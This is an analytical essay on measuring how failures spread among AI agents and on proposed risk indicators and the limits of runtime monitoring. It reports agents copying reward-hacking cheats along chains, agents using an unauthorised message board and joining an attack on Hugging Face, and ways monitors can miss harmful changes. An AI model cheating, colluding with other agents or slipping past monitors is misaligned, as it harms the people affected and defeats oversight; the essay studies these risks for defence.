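In an example with invented numbers, an agent sees five programs and copies a cheat 10 per cent of the time. On easy tasks, where it passes honestly 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6. On hard tasks, where it passes honestly only 25 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2. The agent is no more willing to cheat on the hard tasks, but there are fewer honest programs, so cheats make up a larger share.

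The estimated ratio was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for one model on hard tasks when comments in the code justified the cheat, and cheating grew along the chains. The ratio was below one for the same model on the full set of tasks and for the other model on both sets, and in these cases cheating faded.

Hu and colleagues calculated that cheating should die out once honest programs made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. They then added honest programs in different proportions. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that a branching ratio can predict what a group of agents will do, although the agents worked in a simple chain on one kind of task.

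The interval is wide, and the ranking of models differs between studies. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in Hu and colleagues' tests, but in Vaid's tests the one Claude model, Opus 5.5, was the only model that never did. An estimate for one model and task may therefore be of little use once a company changes the model or the task.

Some other experiments tracked the spread of ordinary errors or ideas. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in groups of cooperating agents and used their messages to estimate the probability that one agent would pass it to another in a single round. The probability was 92 per cent in layered groups and 37 per cent in mesh groups. But agents in mesh groups had more connections, and the error reached 98 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent in layered groups. Agents hardly ever dropped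 an error once they had adopted it. Xie and colleagues' version of the ratio divides by the rate at which agents drop errors, so it becomes unreliable when that rate is close to zero.

Spread can also stall after one step. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents an idea to promote, such as whale conservation, and checked which of the others took it up in their notes. The idea often spread to agents that the first one could message directly, but it usually failed to reach the rest through an intermediate agent. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

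It may be possible to predict cascades by testing single agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often an agent shared a post, depending on how many of the accounts it followed had already shared it. Those measurements predicted how far posts spread in simulated networks. Predictions that ignored how many accounts an agent followed were wrong, and the errors were larger when some agents had many more contacts than others. A hospital could similarly test its ordering agent by showing it wrong figures from one, two or five trading partners.

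### Telling spread from a common cause

Failures that come close together need not have caused one another. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, calculated a ratio of 0.28 from 14 years of line outages, then used the cause that dispatchers had recorded for each outage to divide the cascades into two groups:

| Cascades | Number per year | Branching ratio |
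|---|---|---|
| Weather-related | 101 | 0.55 |
| All others | 377 | 0.13 |

A storm can knock down ten lines in an hour without any of them affecting another, and the timing method would still count them as a cascade. This may partly explain why outages appear to spread four times as easily in bad weather. The average line had outages at a rate of 8.1 a year during storms and 1.1 at other times. Dobson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only 4 to 6 per cent of all outages are independent ones that the method wrongly counts as spread, but they think the share could be much higher in storms. The recorded causes help only partly, because dispatchers gave the cause as unknown for 22 per cent of outages.

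For agents, the closest equivalent to a storm is a failure at a shared model provider. If provider A has problems for an hour, some of its 400 customers' agents may fail at 9:00 and others at 9:20, depending on when they next place an order. Grouping these failures by time would make them look like a cascade even if the agents had never exchanged a message.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on separate tasks used an unauthorised message board to exchange information. According to an investigation that Wu and colleagues cite, about 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Messages from some agents may have drawn in others, but Wu and colleagues note that agents could also have found the board independently or because their tasks gave them the same information. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*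 adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may have changed the agents' behaviour less than one would infer from the number that took part.

Experiments can more cleanly separate errors that spread between agents from errors that come from a shared source. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on the same question with and without a planted error. In some runs they gave the error to every agent, as a bad shared source would, and in others to only one. When only one agent receives the error, any change in what the others do must have come through that agent.

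A second safeguard is to repeat the measurement in a setting where nothing can spread. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly an agent's preferences spread to the agents whose work it judged. The average effect was 0.20 on the study's scale. The same method gave 0.13 when coin flips replaced the judges, so about two thirds of the apparent spread could have been noise. Any indicator of spread between agents needs a comparison like this to avoid counting noise as spread.

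### What measurement in the field would need

Companies' own logs could supply a branching ratio if they recorded the right things. Here is an invented log from one morning in the ordering example:

| Time | Organisation | What happened | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Supplier | Agent published the wrong pack size | Its own error |
| 9:04 | Pharmacy 1 | Agent ordered too much | Supplier's list |
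| 9:05 | Pharmacy 2 | Agent ordered too much | Supplier's list |
| 9:20 | Hospital | Agent copied the wrong quantity | Pharmacy 1's order |
| 9:30 | Shop 1 | Agent stopped | Model provider's outage |
| 9:31 | Shop 2 | Agent stopped | Model provider's outage |

Under the grid engineers' timing rules, this would count as one cascade with four generations. Five of the six failures come after the first generation, so the ratio would be 0.83. The last column shows that other agents caused only three of the six, which gives a ratio of 0.5. With 10 first failures, the expected total would be 60 by the first method and 20 by the second.

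Measuring the size of a cascade requires a definition of failure. This is easy for a power line, which is either connected or not, but harder for an agent, which may repeat a wrong figure, act on it, or mention it only to reject it. Xie and colleagues count an error as adopted if the agent's output states or depends on it, and exclude mentions that reject it. A supervisor could use a similar rule, but people would have to check samples by hand, because an agent may rely on a wrong figure without repeating it.

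The times must also be precise enough to separate generations. Precision to the minute is enough for the grid, but agents can exchange several messages in a few seconds. Some firms' agents may place orders only once a night, so no single gap would separate generations for both fast and slow agents. Records of which agent acted on whose output would make the gaps unnecessary.

Those records are the hardest to get. Inside one company, the software that passes messages between agents can log them, and Xie and colleagues built their map of connections from such logs. Between companies, the pharmacy knows what it read and the supplier knows what it published, but neither can see the whole chain. One fix would be for every order to carry a reference number for the list or message it relied on, and for each company to log that number. A supervisor could then join the logs after an incident without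 asking companies to share all their data beforehand.

Finally, the supervisor needs enough failures to estimate the ratio, and needs more as it approaches 1, where precision matters most. If failures spread independently, 200 of them are enough to estimate a ratio of 0.5 to within about 0.1. At a ratio of 0.9, the same number gives a range from 0.77 to 1.03, so the supervisor couldn't tell whether cascades would die out. Distinguishing 0.9 from 0.95 takes about 1,400 failures.

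### Estimating cascades nobody has seen yet

Small cascades are common, so a supervisor could collect them fairly quickly, but using their ratio to forecast large cascades can give estimates that are too low. In the grid data, the ratio was 0.18 at the first step and rose later in the cascade, which only long cascades could reveal. Engineers who knew only the first ratio would have predicted about half of the outages that actually followed the first generation.

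Dobson estimated that about 1,000 cascades are needed to find the probability that a cascade lasts ten or more generations to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied had about 480 cascades a year, so collecting that many would take about two years. Few other industries record so many failures in the same format.

The total harm is even harder to estimate, because one event can account for most of it. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, studied six years of outages on a local network in the north-eastern United States. The network had 558 events with at least ten outages, and the largest had 1,540. To estimate the average size of these events to within about 10 per cent, the utility would need about 1,090 of them, or nearly 12 years of data.

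Ahmad and Dobson's solution is to average the logarithm of each event's size. On their scale, an event with 1,540 outages counts about twice as much as one with 100, instead of 15 times as much. With about two years of data, the result can show whether large events are becoming more common or more severe. It doesn't measure the expected harm, because the logarithm gives less weight to the events that do the most damage. Ahmad and Dobson also use it to extend the trend to blackouts larger than any on record. They accept that this is very uncertain, but think it better than ignoring the risk. They had to choose how many outages make an event large, and they say the main obstacle to wider use is the lack of experience in choosing that number elsewhere.

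A supervisor of agent ecosystems would have far less data. Even with good logs, the largest cascade in the first few years would probably be a poor guide to the largest possible one. The worst event in six years of grid records had 1,540 outages, but Ahmad and Dobson guess that the worst possible event on that network would have about 5,000.

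## Composite indicators proposed for AI, and the case against relying on monitoring

Since large failures are too rare to learn from, a supervisor might look for conditions that make one more likely. Two papers from 2026 propose doing this with a composite indicator, a single number that combines several measurements. One covers the systems that AI laboratories run internally, and the other covers investors who use AI to trade. Nagaraj and Lee question monitoring itself, arguing that no amount of it can lower the chance of an irreversible failure.

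### Effective Compute-at-Risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows the idea of risk-weighted assets from bank regulation and proposes a similar weight for the AI models that laboratories use in their own research and operations, so that riskier models need more safety testing and tighter controls. Laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only at release.

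The weight is Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), a rough measure of how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A is autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system any laboratory has built so far. R is reach, the share of users and other systems the model could affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

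Mehta works through an invented research agent:

| Factor | Central estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | | The laboratory disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | It has many tools and works on long tasks, but can't release code by itself |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 | About 400 researchers use it, and it writes to a software pipeline that other products rely on |

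The central estimates give 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵. To be cautious, Mehta uses the top of each range instead, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent falls into it only because of the uncertainty.

The range for autonomy is wide because the laboratory disclosed only part of the agent's access to tools, and Mehta deliberately makes secrecy count against a laboratory. In this example, though, even full disclosure about tools might not move the agent out of the strictest tier, because with autonomy at exactly 0.70 and reach still at 0.25, the score is 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is in that tier.

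The laboratory also has to show that it has tested the agent. Testers spent 1,680 hours trying to make it misbehave, but hours count for less if the testers work for the laboratory or had limited access to the model. The weighted total is 588 hours, below the minimum of 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 on a test of whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The agent therefore loses access to the software pipeline, and the laboratory can't give it more users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it. All the thresholds are illustrative.

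### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta proposes the Capability Surge Index to track the whole sector. Its main component is the recent rate of change of total ECAR across the laboratories that regulators designate as systemically important. If the total rose from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ in a quarter, the rate would be 25 per cent. The index also uses two faster inputs: whether any model has crossed a preset danger threshold, and how quickly scores on standard agent tests are rising.

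The index is meant to be used as the credit-to-GDP gap is used for bank capital, again under guided discretion. Laboratories would face stricter requirements when the index rose. Mehta would measure change over weeks to a few quarters, because AI develops much faster than lending. But the proposal sets no threshold for the index and no rule for combining its three parts.

The autonomy scale could also hide a sector-wide surge. Because 1 always means the most autonomous system so far, the autonomy scores would stay the same if every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous. The main part of the index would miss the kind of change it is supposed to detect, although the test scores might pick it up.

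A model's score could fall because a competitor took more risk. If another laboratory built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the research agent's autonomy score would drop from 0.70 to 0.35. Its cautious ECAR would halve to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage. For an index of change over time, it would be better to fix the scale to a base year, as statisticians do for prices.

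Requirements would loosen when AI progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules are more likely to survive changes of government if they visibly loosen in calm periods. But a bank releases its buffer to absorb losses, whereas a pause in progress doesn't make existing models any safer. Total ECAR could be at its highest ever when the controls loosened.

The index would not cover populations of deployed agents, such as hospital ordering agents, because they run on released models, which Mehta leaves for a later phase. Another of Mehta's proposals is closer to what a supervisor of agent ecosystems needs. A government body would raise an alert if the same jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, worked on systems at two or more laboratories within a reporting period. Mehta accepts that nobody yet collects the data needed to measure such links between laboratories.

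Nobody has tested the index on data either. Mehta plans exercises with simulated incidents, such as an insider stealing a model, to measure how quickly people respond. These exercises could improve the response, but they wouldn't show whether the index rises before an incident.

### The AI Monoculture Index

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, study a market in which many investors' AI systems make the same mistakes. Their AI Monoculture Index (AMI) is the product of three factors:

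AMI = φ × ρ × β

- **Adoption (φ)** is the share of institutions that trade on AI predictions.
- **Similarity (ρ)** is how much of the AI systems' error is common to all of them. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they all receive the same signal.
- **Feedback (β)** is how far a wrong price changes the real value of an asset. For example, a company whose shares fall by mistake may find it harder to borrow, and its business then suffers.

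Errors that investors share don't cancel out when many of them trade, as with the ordering agents' forecasts. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar effect among language-model agents in financial markets, where diversification can't remove the part of their combined trading that comes from shared behaviour.

In Meng and Chen's model, each round of mispricing causes r times as much in the next round. The total is 1 + r + r² + …, the same sum as for a cascade of failures, so a shock grows by the multiplier:

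M = 1 / (1 − r), where r = φρβ / λ′ = AMI / λ′

Here λ′ is price impact, meaning how far an order of a given size moves the price. The multiplier applies to losses in the worst cases, relative to a market where nobody uses AI.

Meng and Chen estimate adoption at 0.70, similarity at 0.60 and feedback at 0.28, and the index is the product of the three, 0.118. They estimate r at between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54, so extreme losses would be 18 to 54 per cent larger.

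Those figures can't be calculated from the index alone, because the formula also needs λ′, and the paper's main text gives no value for it. With the three factors at their central estimates, the range for r implies a λ′ between about 0.34 and 0.78. A supervisor who knew only that the index was 0.118 couldn't tell which end of the range applied.

The role of λ′ is also puzzling. In the model it falls as adoption rises, so the multiplier grows faster than the index. Meng and Chen describe this fall as a loss of market depth, but they define λ′ as price impact, and a lower price impact normally means a deeper market, where large orders move the price less. It isn't clear why mistakes should do more damage in a deeper market. Until someone resolves this, the index is at most a rough way to compare markets, not a forecast of losses.

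### Which inputs anyone can observe

Adoption is the only one of the three factors that a supervisor could simply ask about. Even so, Meng and Chen inferred it, along with the other two:

| Input | How Meng and Chen estimated it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, 0.70 | From the trend in how alike institutions' share portfolios are | Portfolios can become more alike for other reasons |
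| Similarity, 0.60 | Returns differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs | Assumes that the AI systems' individual errors are about as large as people's |
| Feedback, 0.28 | From how slowly gaps between prices and estimated values close | Gaps also close slowly when investors are slow to learn |

The estimates of adoption and similarity both depend on how alike institutions behave, so a trend unrelated to AI, such as investors crowding into the largest companies, might raise both. Meng and Chen ran several checks for this but accept that they can't rule out every other explanation.

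Average portfolio similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in the period to the end of 2022, on a scale where 1 means identical portfolios. The rise is statistically clear but small, and the data end before most commercial agents existed. The study did not test whether the index rises before market trouble.

Some of the inputs can be measured in better ways. Surveys can measure adoption directly, and tests that give many models the same tasks can measure similarity. Feedback is the hardest to measure, but Meng and Chen suggest using outages at model suppliers. If AI predictions affect the real value of companies, suddenly losing those predictions should have a detectable effect.

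The same three factors could apply to the hypothetical ordering agents. Adoption would be the share of organisations that use them, and similarity would be how alike their forecasting errors are. Feedback would be how much acting on a wrong forecast helps make it true. If hundreds of agents wrongly predicted an insulin shortage and ordered extra, their orders could cause one.

### What multiplying hides

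Multiplying factors makes sense when the danger comes from their combination. High adoption matters much less if the systems' errors are independent, and adding the factors would not capture that. But multiplying also compounds errors in the estimates of the factors. If each of three factors could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 0.8³ = 0.51 to 1.2³ = 1.73 times the central figure. Mehta's research agent has an ECAR of between 1.65 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵, a nearly fourfold range, even with the compute known exactly.

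This makes growth rates harder to interpret. If full disclosure by the laboratory confirmed the central estimates, the agent's cautious score would fall from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.15 × 10²⁵. An index that summed cautious scores would then show a fall in risk when only disclosure had improved.

Multiplying averages can also understate the danger when factors rise together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents whose expected loss depends on the chance of a harmful action, its severity and how far the harm spreads. Multiplying the three averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775, because an attack raised all three factors at once. To see why, suppose autonomy and reach are both 0.2 half the time and both 0.8 the other half. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the actual product is 0.04 half the time and 0.64 the other half, which averages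 0.34.

A single factor near zero can hide all the others. If every investor used the same AI system but wrong prices had no effect on real values, the AI Monoculture Index would be zero. Prices would still be more volatile in Meng and Chen's model, and an outage at the supplier would still leave every investor without the system.

Mehta anticipated this problem with ECAR. A very capable model that can't reach anything outside its test environment would score almost nothing, but its reach could grow quickly once someone connected it to other systems. Mehta would therefore set a minimum value for the reach of any highly capable model, and recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed. The minimum would largely determine the scores of isolated models, and someone would have to choose it with little evidence.

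Publishing the factors separately would avoid much of this. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools that agents connect to, suggests tracking agents' share of financial transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, and correlations in what they do. It does not give the level at which any of these becomes dangerous. A supervisor could also publish a composite, as long as readers could see which factor had changed.

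### When firms optimise the number

Firms have a reason to reduce any number that determines how strictly regulators treat them, whether or not the risk falls too. Mehta calls this the most important structural weakness of the proposal and cites banks as a cautionary example. Large banks can use their own models to calculate risk weights, and they have chosen favourable assumptions to make their assets look safer.

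Suppose the regulators' standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 100 billion, but the bank's own models give 60 billion. With a capital requirement of 10 per cent, using the models cuts the capital it must hold from 10 billion to 6 billion. Under the latest Basel rules, the models' figure can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one, so the bank would have to hold 7.25 billion, still 2.75 billion less than under the standard method. Regulators also rewrote the rules for trading risk after seeing how banks had gamed them.

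Mehta proposes three similar defences for ECAR:

- **Standard tables** would set out how to score autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would give a model the same score.
- **Dual disclosure** would make laboratories publish both their own score and the standard one. If a laboratory rated the research agent's autonomy at 0.40 and its reach at 0.05, its ECAR would be 6 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the standard figure, and anyone could ask why.
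- **Audits** by outsiders would check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting.

These would make it harder to misreport a system, but a laboratory could still rearrange the system to get a lower score. For example, it could replace the research agent with three slightly different versions, each with a third of the reach. Each would have a cautious score of 2.1 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier, although together they could affect as much as the original. A rule that counted closely related models as one would close this gap, but laboratories would then look for others.

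Testing hours have the same problem. The agent needs 412 more weighted hours, which the laboratory's own staff could supply by working about 1,370 hours, perhaps repeating their earlier tests. Mehta would discount repeated tests, but someone would have to judge which tests were repeats.

The banking comparison may also make the defences look stronger than they are. An auditor can check a bank's loans against its accounts, but Mehta acknowledges that AI capability has no balance sheet. Lenders and investors also charge a bank more when they think it is risky, and no comparable market continuously prices the risk from a laboratory's internal models. Dual disclosure would therefore depend more on regulators noticing the difference and acting on it.

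Mehta considers the objection that such metrics might create a false sense of safety by imitating bank regulation without the conditions that make it work. Mehta replies that the metrics are a starting point, to be tested and corrected in pilots. That is a good reason to collect them, but a weak reason to attach legal limits to them before the pilots have finished.

### The argument that monitoring cannot prevent the worst failures

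Even a perfect indicator only provides information. Nagaraj and Lee modeled mathematically what automated monitors can do with information while agents are running, distinguishing harms that develop over time from instantaneous harms.

For gradual harms, the model tracks a few measures of an agent's riskiness, such as how much a trading agent has borrowed. The agent can switch without warning from normal behaviour to a harmful mode, in which these measures drift towards a limit. Monitors check these measures at intervals, and the readings are noisy and incomplete. When a switch looks likely enough from the readings, a controller slows the agent down or reverses its actions. This works if detection and reaction take less time than the drift to the limit.

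In one example, a trading agent drifts to its limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every 0.1 seconds take about 3.5 seconds to detect a problem with confidence, because each noisy reading adds only a little evidence, and the reaction takes another 0.05 seconds. Detection time is proportional to the interval between checks, so detection would take more than 17 minutes with checks every 30 seconds. To keep this agent within its limit, the monitors have to check at least every 0.57 seconds.

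Extra monitors help less if they share a source of error, just as adding models to a panel helps little when their errors are correlated. Some changes go undetected by every monitor. For example, monitors that only count how many files a coding agent deletes won't detect a change if the agent deletes the same number from the live product instead of a test copy.

Irreversible harms, such as a transfer that nobody can recall, follow a different rule. They arrive at random at an average rate Λ, and the chance of at least one in a period of length T is:

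P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

Neither the number of monitors nor the speed of the controller appears in the formula. If the rate is 1 per cent a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5 per cent, however good the monitoring. Only structural prevention lowers that chance, for example by removing an agent's authority to make payments. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. They note that trading firms already block oversized orders before sending them, instead of relying on someone to notice them afterwards.

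### Where the argument stops holding

The conclusion follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that an irreversible event takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the monitors or the controller do. If nothing the controller does affects the rate, it can't affect the probability either. Their simulations agree with the formula but can't test the assumption, because they generate the events independently of the controller.

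The assumption is reasonable for a harmful action that comes without warning, but it fails if warning signs come first and someone can shut the agent down. Suppose an agent in its harmful mode causes an irreversible event at an average rate of 0.1 an hour and stays in that mode for ten hours. The chance of an event is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent. If monitors notice after an hour and staff switch the agent off, the chance falls to 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent.

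It also fails if the action takes time to become final. Nagaraj and Lee accept this and recommend settlement delays and confirmation steps, which they count as structural prevention. But a delay helps only if someone is watching during it. A hospital could cancel a wrong insulin order before delivery if someone noticed the mistake. Prevention then depends on monitoring, such as checking orders against a record of normal ones.

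In another of the simulations, reviewers could block a harmful action before it happened. More review reduced irreversible losses, but even at best, about 0.00066 losses per session remained, or 660 a year for a service with a million sessions a year. A service of that size would be much safer if it removed the dangerous action altogether.

Monitoring could also push attackers towards irreversible actions, which benefit them before anyone can respond. Nagaraj and Lee derive this result for an attacker whose total effort is fixed. If better detection made attacks less worthwhile overall, some attackers might give up instead.

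The most important exception for supervisors is a warning that leads to structural change. The proof concerns monitors that watch and react while agents run. An indicator such as concentration or the branching ratio works over months or years and is meant to prompt the kind of prevention that Nagaraj and Lee recommend. They themselves suggest that operators could track the branching ratio and keep it below one by separating groups of agents from one another.

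Suppose irreversible failures occur at a rate of 2 per cent a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 18 per cent. If a rising indicator leads a supervisor after two years to require changes that cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, the expected number of failures over the ten years is 2 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.005 = 0.08, and the chance of at least one falls to 7.7 per cent. The changes reduce the risk, but without the indicator the supervisor might have required them too late or not at all.
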